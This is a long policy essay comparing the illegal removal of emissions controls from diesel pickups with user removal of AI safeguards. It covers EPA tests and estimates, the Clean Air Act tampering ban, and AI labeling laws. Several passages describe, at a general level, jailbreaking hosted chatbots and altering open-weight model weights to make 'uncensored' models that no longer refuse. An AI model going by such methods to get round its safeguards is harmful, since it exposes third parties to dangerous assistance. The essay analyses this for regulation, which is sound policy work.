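# Diesel emissions delete kits and what they teach about user-removed AI safeguards

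## What delete kits remove, and what AI safeguards an owner can remove

A delete kit is a set of parts and software that removes the pollution controls from a diesel vehicle, most often a heavy pickup truck. American companies have sold these kits openly since about 2009, largely online. The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, forbids selling or installing them, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it. *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), the EPA's review of its own investigations, estimates that owners removed the controls from more than 550,000 pickups in a decade.

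Consumer AI products raise a similar problem. Most have safeguards intended to prevent harmful use or unsafe operation, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb, a filter on generated pictures, or a camera in a car that checks whether the driver is watching the road. Some owners dislike these features, and some can remove them. Diesel enforcement is a useful comparison because it is a rare case in which a government has spent years trying to keep ordinary people from removing an unwanted safeguard from something they own. How many of its lessons apply to AI depends on what a person removes in each case.

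### How a diesel pickup controls its pollution

The two most important pollutants in diesel exhaust are nitrogen oxides (NOx) and particulate matter. NOx are gases that form when fuel burns very hot, and they contribute to smog. Particulate matter is soot and other fine particles, many small enough to inhale. EPA's enforcement alert *Aftermarket Defeat Devices and Tampering are Illegal and Undermine Vehicle Emissions Controls* (2020) links these emissions to early death in people with heart or lung disease, heart attacks and worse asthma.

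Manufacturers added the controls in layers as federal limits tightened. McGlothlin (2022), in *Clean Diesel 101*, a guide for truck owners, describes each layer and how it breaks. Exhaust gas recirculation came to pickups in the early 2000s. A valve sends part of the exhaust back into the engine's intake. That gas has lost nearly all its oxygen, so it lowers the combustion temperature and leaves less oxygen to form NOx. Before the exhaust reaches the intake, a cooler has to lower its temperature by as much as 800 to 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit.

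In 2007 the soot limit fell to 96 percent below its 1991 level, and manufacturers added the diesel particulate filter, which traps the particles in the exhaust pipe. *How an Aftertreatment System Works*, an explainer from the engine maker Cummins, puts the reduction at more than 90 percent. The filter fills up, so the truck has to clean it. When the pressure difference across the filter grows too large, the engine computer adds extra fuel, which heats the exhaust and burns the soot to ash. Mechanics call this regeneration, and it lowers the truck's mileage.

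The 2010 limit on NOx led truck makers to adopt selective catalytic reduction. The truck sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a mix of about one third urea and two thirds purified water, into the hot exhaust. The heat turns the urea into ammonia, which reacts with NOx over a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. Ford and General Motors added the system to their 2011 heavy pickups, and Ram followed with its 2013 models. The owner has to keep a separate tank of the fluid full.

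Software controls all of this equipment. The engine computer sets how much fuel to inject and when, how far to open the recirculation valve, when to clean the filter and how much fluid to spray. On-board diagnostics (OBD), the system that monitors the vehicle's emissions controls, reads sensors along the exhaust. When it detects a fault, it stores a code and turns on the check-engine light. For some faults the computer also cuts engine power, which truckers call a derate. According to EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Guidance* (2025), the settings that manufacturers long used would slow a truck to five miles per hour within four hours of running out of fluid. The agency has since asked for gentler settings, and EPA (2026) lists a proposal to end derates on new highway engines.

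The layered emissions controls work. EPA reports that a modern diesel pickup emits about 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, roughly a fiftieth of what was normal in the 1980s. Manufacturers more than doubled the trucks' power over the same period.

### What is in a delete kit

A kit undoes these layers with hardware and software. The main piece of hardware is a straight pipe, a hollow length of exhaust that bolts in place of the catalysts and the filter. Other parts disable the recirculation system. The software, called a delete tune, replaces the engine computer's instructions and tables. The owner loads it with a tuner, a small device that plugs into the truck. EPA calls it a full delete when an owner removes or disables all the emissions hardware.

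All of this was easy to buy. In 2013 a contractor working for EPA ordered three tuners online as an ordinary customer. Eastern Research Group's *Investigation Summary Report* (2014) also records the purchase of a straight pipe for $255, by credit card, in the parking lot of the sandwich shop where the seller worked.

The same investigation shows why owners can rarely remove the hardware without also changing the software. Ford lent the investigators a 2011 F-350 pickup and the use of its test laboratory. Ford's staff confirmed that if someone took off the exhaust controls and started the engine on factory software, the diagnostics would immediately store fault codes, turn on the warning light and shut the engine off. Because the truck had to move from the garage to the test area after the straight pipe went on, the investigators loaded a delete tune beforehand. All three tuners kept the truck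 running. The warning light stayed off with two of them. With the third, it came on with a code for non-factory software, but the truck still drove normally.

The tune is the most essential part of a delete kit. One of the three tuners shut the recirculation valve through software alone, leaving the valve and its plumbing in place. Tune makers generally restrict a tune to one truck at a time, typically by asking for the vehicle identification number.

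### Why owners do it

According to EPA, owners delete emissions controls to avoid the cost and time of maintenance, to gain power or mileage, and to customize their trucks. McGlothlin, writing for owners of these trucks, describes the maintenance problems. The recirculation valve on one Ford engine of the 2000s has a reputation for sticking within 20,000 miles. Filters eventually need to be replaced or taken off the truck for cleaning, often when the truck is already old. Exhaust fluid freezes in cold weather and can damage a full tank if the heater fails. But McGlothlin considers the big components fairly robust and the sensors the biggest problem. They fail often, and when they do, they set off the warning light and hurt mileage.

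Owners also complain about downtime. A failed sensor can trigger the same derate as an empty diesel exhaust fluid tank, so a driver may be slowed to a crawl mid-delivery even though the rest of the emissions system works. EPA notes that in 2021 one sensor error led to failures across all vehicle and engine brands and an industry-wide recall.

Shops also advertise better mileage, longer life for expensive parts and savings of thousands of dollars, according to the news site Florida Bulldog. Tests support the mileage claim. In city driving, the Ford went from 13.2 miles per gallon to between 14.0 and 14.6, a gain of 7 to 11 percent. A 2012 Ram 3500 gained 6 to 9 percent, depending on the kind of driving, according to Eastern Research Group's *Investigation Summary Report* (2013). At 15,000 miles a year, the Ford's best result would save about 110 gallons of diesel a year. The true saving may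 be larger, because regenerating the filter burns extra fuel on the road and neither truck had to do it during the tests. But both trucks gained about 3 percent from tunes that left the emissions controls in place, so not all of the saving comes from the delete.

One tuner's menu offered up to 125 extra horsepower with the filter on and up to 200 with it off, so an owner could also get much of the extra power without deleting anything. Such a tune can still break the law; EPA has found that retuning alone can triple NOx. The factory controls can also help an engine make power. McGlothlin writes that General Motors engineers called exhaust fluid "horsepower juice" because cleaning up NOx in the exhaust let them run the engine harder.

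Taste is the easiest motive to underrate. Another tuner let the user set the fueling on a scale from one to five, with "less smoke" at one end and "more smoke" at the other.

The age of the trucks also suggests that repair bills are only part of the explanation. EPA estimated that about half of all deletes happen when the truck is three years old or younger, and more than 85 percent by age eight. The estimate is rough because it compares the year a tune was sold with the average model year of the trucks it fits. But few three-year-old pickups need a new filter, so many owners must be deleting to avoid problems they expect, or for power, mileage and looks.

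### What comes out of a deleted truck

EPA found that, on average, a full delete raises NOx by 30 to 300 times and particulates by 15 to 40 times. These ranges are wide and come from a small sample. *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*, in The Day, reports that the agency's wider estimate is based on three test trucks. Eastern Research Group's reports on the Ford and the Ram show where the ranges come from. The figures below are for city driving with a warm engine.

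| Truck | NOx (grams per mile) | Particulates (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| Ford F-350 (2011), factory condition | 0.03 | 0.0017 |
| Ford, straight pipe, recirculation off, first tuner | 10.5 | 0.065 |
| Ford, straight pipe, recirculation off, second tuner | 8.4 | 0.069 |
| Ford, straight pipe, recirculation still working | 1.3 | 0.210 |
| Ram 3500 (2012), factory condition | 0.23 | 0.0039 |
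| Ram, deleted | 7.5 | 0.062 |

The Ford's emissions rose by higher multiples than the Ram's because the Ford was cleaner before the deletion. Once deleted, the two trucks were about equally dirty. The Ford had the fluid system, which removed about 97 percent of the NOx leaving the engine. The Ram was built a year too early to have one and relied on a less effective catalyst.

In the Ford tests, removing the exhaust equipment alone multiplied NOx by about 44, and shutting off exhaust recirculation as well multiplied it again by six to eight. The tune that left recirculation working produced the least NOx and by far the most soot. Recirculating exhaust in a diesel engine involves a familiar trade-off, since it suppresses NOx but makes combustion sootier, and a truck with a straight pipe has no filter to catch the soot.

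The 300-fold figure depends on the test conditions. Catalysts work best when hot, and these tests used a warm engine. The official certification test starts with a cold engine, and Ford had certified this engine family at 0.30 grams per mile on that test. The deleted truck emitted about 30 times that much. The Ram's NOx rose about ninefold on the highway but less than fourfold in hard driving, because the factory truck was itself much dirtier in hard driving. Its soot in hard driving rose more than sixtyfold. The investigators ran each deleted configuration only once per driving pattern, and they left one catalyst in the Ram for practical reasons, which may have lowered its measured emissions.

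I would not let any of this obscure the size of the effect.

Cummins put the normal variation between runs on this kind of Ram at about 0.03 grams of NOx per mile, and the delete added more than seven grams per mile.

### Where an AI safeguard sits

A truck owner can reach the emissions controls because they are bolted to the truck. Whether a user can reach an AI product's safeguard depends on whether it is on the company's computers, in a downloadable file, or in a device.

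A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a hosted service, meaning the model runs on the company's machines and customers reach it through an account. The company trains the model to refuse some requests and may also filter what goes in and what comes out. Customers cannot remove these safeguards because they don't hold the model or the filters. They can get around them by wording a request so that the refusal fails (jailbreaking) or by switching off whatever the company allows them to switch off, but the safeguards stay in place for everyone else. The company can also search its records for such attempts, close accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once, though new weaknesses keep turning up.

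Other companies publish open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and run. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The model's tendency to refuse is spread through the same numbers as its other abilities, so an owner can't remove it as a separate part. Instead, the owner alters the numbers until the model stops refusing and saves the result as a new file, which users call an uncensored model. Any filter that the company runs around its own hosted copy is a separate program, which a person running the model at home can leave out. An uncensored model is the closest AI comes to the delete tune, which is also an altered file, but it needs only a computer, while the tune needs a truck and usually a pipe.

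A car with assisted driving is the remaining case. While the car steers, a camera checks that the driver's eyes are on the road. If they are not, the car gives a warning and eventually withdraws the assistance. The owner possesses the whole system, so removing the safeguard works much as it does on a pickup, by blocking a sensor, giving it false input, or changing the software that reads it. One difference is that many of these cars stay connected to the manufacturer, which can send new software after the sale.

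A product can fall under more than one of these headings. A company may host a model that it also publishes, and camera glasses may record on the device while a hosted model interprets the pictures. It is therefore safer to classify each safeguard by where it is located than to classify whole products.

### Where trucks and AI products differ

For each deleted truck, somebody has to buy parts, fit them and load a tune that the seller has locked to that truck. Sellers lock tunes so that each customer pays, and EPA could estimate the number of deleted trucks only because of the resulting sales records. An uncensored model takes skill to make once. After that, copying it is nearly free, the copies work for anyone, and redistributors repackage them to run easily on home computers. Usually nobody is selling anything, so there are no invoices to subpoena. Shutting down a tune maker can cut off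 the supply of new tunes and support for old ones, but taking down one copy of a model leaves all the others working.

A regulator can also measure a truck's emissions per mile and multiply by the miles it has left to estimate its total pollution. EPA's total was more than 570,000 tons of excess NOx over the lifetimes of the trucks it counted. Emissions can be measured outside the laboratory too. TRUE Initiative (2024), a research project on real-world emissions, cites its earlier compilation of about 60 million records from more than 100,000 vehicles, which identified particular pickup models with high emissions. A deleted truck pollutes on every mile, whatever its owner intends, but an altered model does harm only if somebody asks it for something harmful, gets a useful answer and acts on it. Testers can count how often a model refuses a list of dangerous requests. A low count, like a straight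 pipe found under a truck, shows that the safeguard is gone but not how much harm has resulted. For any one copy on a home computer, there is usually no way to find that out.

Safeguards also differ in whom they protect. Emissions controls protect whoever breathes the air nearby, while the owner pays for repairs. Similarly, the recording light on camera glasses protects the person in front of the lens, and a chatbot's refusal to help make a weapon protects strangers. But a chatbot's refusal to describe methods of suicide mainly protects the person asking, and a driver-monitoring camera protects the driver along with everyone else on the road. When a safeguard protects its owner, the owner has some reason to keep it, and the case for forcing it on an unwilling adult is weaker. The diesel experience bears most directly on safeguards that protect other people, because the person who removes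 one gets the benefit and somebody else gets the harm.

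## Writing the prohibition

A legislature that wants to stop people from removing a safeguard has to decide which acts to forbid and who must obey. For pollution controls, section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act forbids removing a control in part (A) and making, selling or installing a product that defeats one in part (B). The present wording dates from 1990, almost two decades before companies began selling delete kits. It covers delete tunes even though it doesn't mention software.

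### What the two bans require

Part (A), as the U.S. Code prints it in *Title 42 § 7522* (2009), protects any "device or element of design" that a manufacturer installed to comply with federal emissions rules. EPA counts fuel injection timing and fault codes as protected elements, along with hardware such as sensors, filters and catalysts. Before the vehicle reaches its first owner, nobody may remove or disable such an element, even unknowingly. After that, the ban applies only to a person who acts knowingly, so a mechanic who cracks a sensor by accident has not tampered. US courts usually take "knowingly" to mean knowledge of the facts, not of the law, so believing it was legal is no defense for an owner who removes a filter on purpose. Congress also lets a mechanic take a filter off to fix it, or to reach something behind it, as long as the system works properly afterwards.

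Part (B) has more elements. The government has to show that:

1. a person made, sold, offered for sale or installed something;
2. it was a "part or component" intended for use with a motor vehicle, or as part of one;
3. "a principal effect" of it is to bypass, defeat or disable a control;
4. the manufacturer installed that control to comply with the emissions rules;
5. the person knew, or should have known, that someone was selling, installing or using the part for that purpose.

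The word "intended" refers to the part's use with a vehicle, so the government does not have to show that the maker wanted anyone to defeat an emissions control.

EPA enforces both bans against software as well as hardware. *EPA Tampering Policy* (Bodine, 2020), a memorandum from the agency's then head of enforcement, gives tunes and tuners as examples of defeat devices. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similarly broad view of "part or component" in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk, whose plug-in device loads tunes onto trucks, argued that its product was an accessory, like a phone or a GPS unit. The court disagreed, relying on a 1992 dictionary that defines a part as a detachable piece of a system. It added that if only integral pieces of a car counted, Congress would have had no reason to write "intended for use with".

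The federal bans in Section 203(a)(3) do not forbid driving a deleted truck or owning a delete kit. Some states fill part of this gap by forbidding people to drive, sell or register a tampered vehicle, according to EPA. Bodine notes that the federal bans apply for the vehicle's entire life, even after the warranty has run out.

### How the ban came to cover everyone

Congress widened the tampering ban in steps, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. In 1970 it forbade manufacturers and dealers to knowingly remove an emission control after sale. In 1977 it extended the ban to fleet operators and anyone in the business of repairing, servicing, selling, leasing or trading vehicles. A private owner could still remove the controls at home without breaking the federal ban. The section also forbids "the causing" of each act, but a company could make the necessary part and leave the installation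 to the customer unless the government could show that the company had caused a repair shop's violation.

The 1990 amendments closed both gaps. In part (A), "any manufacturer or dealer" became "any person". In part (B), Congress replaced the list of trades with the ban on defeat devices.

The change to part (B) did more for diesel enforcement, because one tune maker may supply thousands of trucks. EPA analyzed the records of 26 sellers for its estimate of deleted pickups, and a government can find 26 sellers far more easily than half a million owners. A ban on removal alone would have left EPA to look for each owner separately.

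### Why Congress chose effect over intent

The parts industry objected to part (B) before it became law. On 23 September 1987 Julian Morris of the Automotive Parts and Accessories Association testified to a House subcommittee about an earlier draft, whose test was whether tampering was a principal "use" of a part. He called this test an "impossible qualitative determination", because the same part might also have legitimate principal uses. The association wanted Congress to require specific intent, meaning proof that the maker intended the part for tampering.

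Congress did not add that requirement. The Second Circuit recounts this history in a footnote and concludes that Congress deliberately chose effect over intent. A lobbyist's failed request is weak evidence of what several hundred legislators intended, but the enacted text supports the same conclusion. Its test is what the part does and what the seller knew or should have known.

The effects test makes cases easier to prove. A regulator can buy the product, fit it to a truck and measure the exhaust, as EPA's contractor did with the Ford and the Ram, without needing an email in which the seller admits the purpose. The test also makes disclaimers much less useful to sellers. EPA found that most or all of the devices used on the deleted pickups were claimed to be for competition only, and it answered that too many had been sold for the claim to be believable. Under an intent test, each of those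 sellers could have told a court that it meant its customers to race, and an AI developer who labels a refusal-stripping tool "for research only" could make much the same argument.

The burden falls on people who make general-purpose products. Morris had a point about them, which the knowledge requirement only partly addresses. A maker who could not have known about any tampering is not liable. But the maker of a popular general tool nearly always knows that some customers misuse it, and the statute requires only knowledge of "such use", regardless of how common it was. That maker's liability therefore depends on whether the misuse is a principal effect.

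Neither Congress nor the courts have set a threshold for when an effect is principal. Because the statute refers to "a" principal effect, a product can have several. The Second Circuit drew on dictionary definitions that range from "chief" to "considerable". If a fifth of a tool's users disabled a safeguard with it, that effect would be considerable but hardly chief. The court did not have to choose between the definitions because it was deciding only whether the government's complaint could go forward. It found the complaint's account of widespread use sufficient, even though the complaint did not give the share of posts on the company's online forum that concerned deletes.

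A product's effect depends partly on what customers do with it, so it could also be lawful when it goes on sale and later become a defeat device without any change by its maker. A careful maker can respond by dropping features that mainly serve tampering, or by refusing to help customers tamper. An intent test would make these precautions unnecessary for such a maker, but it would also let sellers avoid the prohibition by keeping quiet about the product's purpose.

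EPA applies the test less strictly than it could. Bodine writes that, under a practice dating from 1974, the agency typically takes no enforcement action against anyone who has documented good reason to think that a part does not raise emissions. EPA can change this policy at any time.

### AI and copying laws with a similar ban

China's labelling rules come closest to section 203(a)(3). Under the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), companies must label AI-generated material with hidden file data identifying the provider and, in many cases, with a visible notice. Article 10 forbids any organization or individual to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal a label, or to provide tools or services for doing so. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) dates the start of enforcement to 1 September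 2025.

Like the American rule, the Chinese rules ban both the act and the means, but they depend on malice, which they do not define. Some such limit is useful in practice because hidden labels are easily lost. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Oxford China Policy Lab, 2026) points out that taking a screenshot or converting a file to another format can erase them. A ban on every product with that effect would cover ordinary photo software. The word "principal" in the American test would probably protect such software, whereas in China the protection comes from the user's lack of malice.

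In China, too, the effect of removing a label is a poor guide to whether the removal was lawful. Article 9 lets a provider supply content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the provider keeps the logs for at least six months. Some companies charge for this. ByteDance's image service Dreamina, for example, puts a watermark on free users' pictures but not on those of paying customers. A person who removes the visible mark with a separate tool gets a similar-looking picture, but without the agreement and the log that Article 9 requires.

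Nearly ten months after the rules banning removal tools took effect, the Oxford China Policy Lab found that open-source tools and paid removal services were still easy to obtain, despite official campaigns against them. The rules set no penalties of their own, and Article 13 leaves violations to be handled under other laws.

California takes a narrower approach in its AI Transparency Act, which covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required these companies to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The Act does not cover text. A company that licenses its system to another business must require the licensee by contract to keep the disclosure feature working. If the company learns that a licensee has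 disabled the feature, it must withdraw the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

The deadline may change. On 7 September 2026, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* still set it at 96 hours, but a pending bill, SB 1000, would cut it to 72 and extend the Act to smaller systems. The state Senate had passed the bill 33 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

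The California Act resembles the Clean Air Act of 1970 in whom it regulates. It places duties on the company and its commercial partners, not on the public, and it does not ban tools that strip disclosures. Morgan Lewis lists providers, large platforms and makers of recording devices as the parties who face civil penalties, but not licensees. A licensee that disables the disclosure feature loses its licence, while its supplier risks a penalty for acting too slowly. This can work when the licensee uses the system through the supplier's computers, because the supplier can cut off access. If the licensee has downloaded the model, withdrawing the licence makes further use unlawful, but the file still works. From January 2027 the Act will also forbid hosting platforms from knowingly offering systems that lack the disclosure.

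Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, also bans both an act and the tools for it. It forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and it separately forbids making or providing tools for breaking either such locks or locks that prevent copying. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily to break locks, if it has only limited commercial use otherwise, or if its maker markets it for breaking them. This gives general tools more protection than the Clean Air Act does. A product with two equally important uses, one of them unlawful, could easily be a defeat device, but under section 1201 it would usually be legal unless the seller advertised the unlawful use.

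Section 1201 does little for AI safeguards, however. It protects locks on copyrighted works, and a model's refusal is not a lock, because someone who has downloaded an open-weight model already has all of it. Encryption on a model file inside an app would fit the statute better.

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence would be five years. The offence would apply whether or not the original model had a safeguard, and whether or not the person removed one. The prosecution would have to show that someone made or adapted the tool for that purpose, so the offence would not cover an ordinary image generator that a determined user could misuse.

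The European Union's AI Act does not forbid modifying a model, but someone who changes a general-purpose model enough legally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties for the change. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission set the usual threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who make uncensored models will almost never reach the threshold.

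| Law | What it protects | Who must obey | What makes a tool illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 203(a)(3) | Controls installed to meet emissions rules | Anyone | Defeating a control is a principal effect, and the seller knows or should know of that use |
| China's labelling measures | Labels on AI-generated content | Anyone | Someone provides it for malicious removal of labels |
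| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden disclosures in images, video and audio | Large providers, their licensees, and hosting platforms from 2027 | No ban on removal tools |
| US copyright law, section 1201 | Locks on copyrighted works | Anyone | Its main design, its marketing, or a lack of other commercial use |
| UK bill (2025 text) | No particular safeguard | Anyone, including people who only possess the tool | Someone made or adapted it to create child abuse images |
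| EU AI Act | No particular safeguard | Those who modify a model on a large scale | No ban on removal tools |

### Most AI safeguards are not legally required

The fourth element of part (B) is easy to overlook in a diesel case because everybody agrees it is met. A manufacturer must obtain a certificate from EPA before selling a vehicle, and Bodine explains that the application must describe the elements of design that control emissions. So when an investigator finds a straight pipe where the catalyst should be, the application on file shows what the manufacturer installed there and why. EPA judges a mechanic's work against the same certified design.

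Most AI safeguards are voluntary. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse certain requests may change those refusals next month, and no regulator has approved a list of them. If a legislature copied part (B) and replaced "motor vehicle" with "AI product", the ban would cover almost nothing, because hardly any AI safeguard is there "in compliance with regulations".

Even with a legal requirement, someone would have to decide when a model's refusals have stopped working, which is harder than checking whether a filter is in an exhaust pipe. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests before its owner alters it and 60 afterwards. The safeguard is weaker but still there, and a court would need a standard for deciding whether the owner had disabled it.

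Labels avoid much of this trouble because an inspector can open a file and check whether it complies, which probably helps explain why the Chinese and Californian provisions are about labels. California specifies what the hidden disclosure must contain, including the system's name and version and the date. Alongside its measures, China issued a mandatory technical standard that covers details such as the width of the visible mark.

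A legislature has three ways to deal with the lack of a list of required AI safeguards. The first is to require particular safeguards and forbid their removal, as the Clean Air Act does. This would be a large step for open-weight models, because requiring every published model to refuse certain requests would in effect restrict which models anyone may publish.

Alternatively, it can protect whatever safeguards companies choose to install, on the model of section 1201. That is quicker, but a company could then call almost any restriction a safeguard. Lexmark, a printer maker, used section 1201 to sue a business whose chips let rival toner cartridges work in its printers. In 2004 an appeals court threw out the injunction Lexmark had won.

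The remaining choice is to ban tools made for a specific harm without referring to safeguards, as in the UK bill. This suits harms that a court can recognize from the output alone. It works less well for dangerous information, since the same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner.

### Three products under the Clean Air Act test

The Clean Air Act does not apply to the following products because none of them is a vehicle part. Suppose a legislature copied section 203(a)(3) for AI products and also required the safeguard in question.

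A program that only strips refusals from open-weight models would be an illegal defeat device. It has no other effect to weigh against removing the safeguard, and its author plainly knows how people use it. The program would qualify even though it alters the model once and is then no longer needed, because a tuner works on a truck in much the same way. If the law did not require refusals, the fourth element would not be met and the program would be legal.

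A ban copied from part (B) may be too harsh in some cases. A researcher who writes such a program to find out how easily refusals can be removed would violate it, because "manufacture" is enough and the reason does not matter. Models also refuse some harmless requests, and an owner may only want to stop that. A straight pipe on a road truck has no similarly innocent use, so Congress had less reason to write a research exemption into part (B), but a copied ban would need one.

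The uncensored model the program produces is harder to classify. The statute would have to specify whether the regulated product is the model or the chat program that runs it. If it is the model, the uncensored version is like a deleted truck. Whoever altered it has violated part (A), but section 203(a)(3) does not forbid passing on a deleted truck, so people who share copies would not violate it. If it is the chat program, the model is a component, and an uncensored one is a defeat device much like a delete tune.

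The verbs would also need to change. Part (B) applies to people who manufacture, sell, offer to sell or install, but many redistributors give files away. A redistributor who converts a model to run on home computers might count as a manufacturer, while one who only posts another copy does none of the four things. Section 1201 and the Chinese measures both cover people who "provide" a tool, and that word would suit free software better.

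A general fine-tuning library would be legal. Developers use these libraries to train existing models further, teaching them legal vocabulary, a company's writing style or a new language. Somebody could also use one to train away refusals, and further training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it. But neither would normally be a principal effect of the library. The Second Circuit likewise said that its ruling would not affect general tools for reprogramming vehicles unless defeating emissions controls was one of their principal effects. The lower court had dismissed the case against a business that sold only EZ Lynk's plug-in device, which could not defeat emissions controls without a tune.

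The library's position would weaken if its maintainers added a ready-made recipe for removing refusals and many people downloaded the library for that recipe. They would do better to leave the recipe out, or at least put it in a separate package so that a finding against one would not also apply to the other.

A sticker cut to cover the recording light on a particular model of camera glasses would be illegal for the same reason as the refusal stripper, because it has one function and is a detachable piece intended for use with the product. The light still shines underneath, but "bypass" and "defeat" are broad enough to include blocking it from view. Shops could go on selling black tape, which also hides the light, because hiding recording lights is a trivial part of its use.

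A wearer who applies the purpose-made sticker has installed a defeat device and broken part (B). Using tape does not break part (B), and part (A) forbids only removing a control or rendering it inoperative, so the wearer could argue that the light is still there and still works. To cover tape, a legislature would have to add a word such as "obstruct" to part (A).

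## Estimating how much tampering there is

An agency enforcing a ban needs some idea of how many people are breaking it, both to decide how many staff to assign and to judge later whether enforcement has made a difference. Owners who tamper have no reason to report themselves, so EPA worked backwards from sales records, and in November 2020 it estimated that more than 550,000 pickups had been deleted. The method is simple enough to follow by hand, and doing so shows how much of the figure comes from records and how much from guesses.

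### From sales records to trucks

EPA assumed one deleted truck for each delete tune or tuner sold, since sellers lock a tune to a single truck and nearly every delete needs a tune. Counting tunes also avoids counting a truck twice when it has both a straight pipe and recirculation parts.

The agency's engineers listed every line of delete-tuning products they knew of, 57 lines from 32 manufacturers. They had sales figures from the manufacturer for 18 lines and only from distributors for another 27. They had no data on the remaining 12, so the total leaves them out. Distributors often sell to one another, so when several companies reported selling the same line, the engineers used figures from only one of them to avoid double counting.

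A distributor's figures cover only its own sales, and other shops may have sold the same tuner. EPA did not know each distributor's market share, so it assumed 25, 50 or 75 percent, depending on how many other sellers it could find. If it could confirm only one or two other websites offering the tuner, it assumed 75 percent. It then divided the distributor's sales by that share to estimate the tuner's total sales.

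Suppose a distributor reported 3,000 sales of a tuner and EPA found two other websites offering it. If EPA assumed the distributor had 75 percent of the market, it would divide 3,000 by 0.75 and estimate 4,000 trucks, including 1,000 with no sales record. If EPA had found many competitors and assumed 25 percent, the estimate would have been 12,000. The number of websites is a weak guide to market share because a national dealer and a tiny shop count equally.

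Recorded sales covered 352,109 trucks, which EPA calls "confirmed". Scaling raised the total to 557,478, so 37 percent of the published figure comes from the assumed shares. Those shares must have been below 63 percent on average. They would have averaged 63 percent if every confirmed sale had come from a distributor, but some came from manufacturers, whose figures EPA did not scale.

The table gives EPA's results by the controls each truck had when new. The last column divides the tons by the trucks.

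| Original controls (model years) | Confirmed trucks | After scaling | Excess NOx (US tons) | Excess NOx per truck (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recirculation and a simple catalyst (2003–2006) | 57,000 | 73,000 | 16,770 | 0.2 |
| The same plus a particulate filter (2008–2010) | 100,000 | 130,000 | 65,114 | 0.5 |
| Filter plus a catalyst that traps NOx (2007–2012) | 78,000 | 151,000 | 159,001 | 1.1 |
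| Filter plus exhaust fluid system (2010 onward) | 116,000 | 204,000 | 329,539 | 1.6 |
| All | 352,109 | 557,478 | 570,423 | 1.0 |

Scaling nearly doubled the number of trucks with NOx-trapping catalysts but added less than a third to the two oldest groups.

Assuming one truck per tune can overcount or undercount deleted trucks. A customer who replaces one company's tuner with another's counts twice, and a tuner that never leaves a dealer's shelf counts as a deleted truck. But an owner may be able to return one truck to its factory software and use the same tuner on the next, so that two deleted trucks count as one. EPA also acknowledges that some sellers kept their delete business out of their books, so the sales records are incomplete.

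To turn the count into a rate, EPA divided it by the 3.8 million heavy diesel pickups of model year 2003 or newer that were registered in the United States in 2016. It left out older trucks because they probably had no such controls to remove. The result is 14.7 percent, or 9 percent with confirmed trucks alone. However, the sales run through 2019 and the registrations stop at 2016, so a new truck bought and deleted in 2018 is in the numerator but not the denominator. The numerator also includes trucks that were deleted and then scrapped before 2016. Both mismatches make the rate look higher than it was.

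EPA also estimated rates by state. In 18 of its cases, it had invoices showing the customer's location, with more than 150,000 left after it excluded sales to online retailers. It divided the national total among the states in proportion to those invoices. The estimated rate was highest in North Dakota, at about 26 percent of newer diesel pickups, and lowest in California, at under 3 percent. These figures are accurate only if the customers of those 18 sellers live in roughly the same places as other sellers' customers.

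### From trucks to tons

EPA estimated the extra pollution with one formula, which it applied to each product line separately:

excess emissions = number of deleted trucks × miles each has left to drive × (emissions per mile when deleted − emissions per mile in factory condition)

The engineers estimated miles from the agency's standard tables, which show how far pickups of each age travel in a year and how many are still on the road, out to 30 years. A truck deleted at age three adds more pollution than one deleted at age eight because it has more miles left to drive.

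EPA based its figures for emissions per mile on laboratory tests where it had them, and otherwise on the levels to which manufacturers had certified their engines. General Motors had certified one 2009 engine at 1.2 grams of NOx per horsepower-hour, a measure based on the work the engine does. For the deleted version, EPA used 3.6 grams, the certified level of the 2002 engine, which was the last of its type without these controls. That triples the NOx, but laboratory tests of deleted trucks found increases of at least thirtyfold. The estimate is therefore probably low for any group without test data.

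In EPA's tests, deleted trucks emitted roughly eight to ten grams of NOx per mile and factory trucks a small fraction of a gram, so the difference is about nine grams per mile. A truck with 150,000 miles left would therefore emit an extra 1.35 million grams, or about 1.5 US tons. For the 204,066 trucks in the newest group, that comes to about 304,000 tons. EPA's estimate for the group is 329,539 tons, which at nine grams per mile would mean about 163,000 miles left per truck.

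These newest trucks make up 37 percent of the total but 58 percent of the excess NOx, because they were originally the cleanest. The tonnage covers the rest of each truck's life, so it isn't comparable to a figure for one year's emissions. It also assumes that no owner ever reinstalls the controls.

### What the 15 percent leaves out

EPA said it had no national estimate of tampering. It had counted only full deletes on pickups with a weight rating of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds, done with products whose sales records it had obtained. Its investigators had also found tampering on lighter pickups, big rigs, motorcycles and farm equipment.

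Even EPA soon dropped the caveats. In *PPEI and President Kory Willis Plead Guilty* (2022), a news release about a tuning company, the agency said the 2020 report had found that owners had illegally removed the emissions controls from about 15 percent of American diesel trucks originally certified with them.

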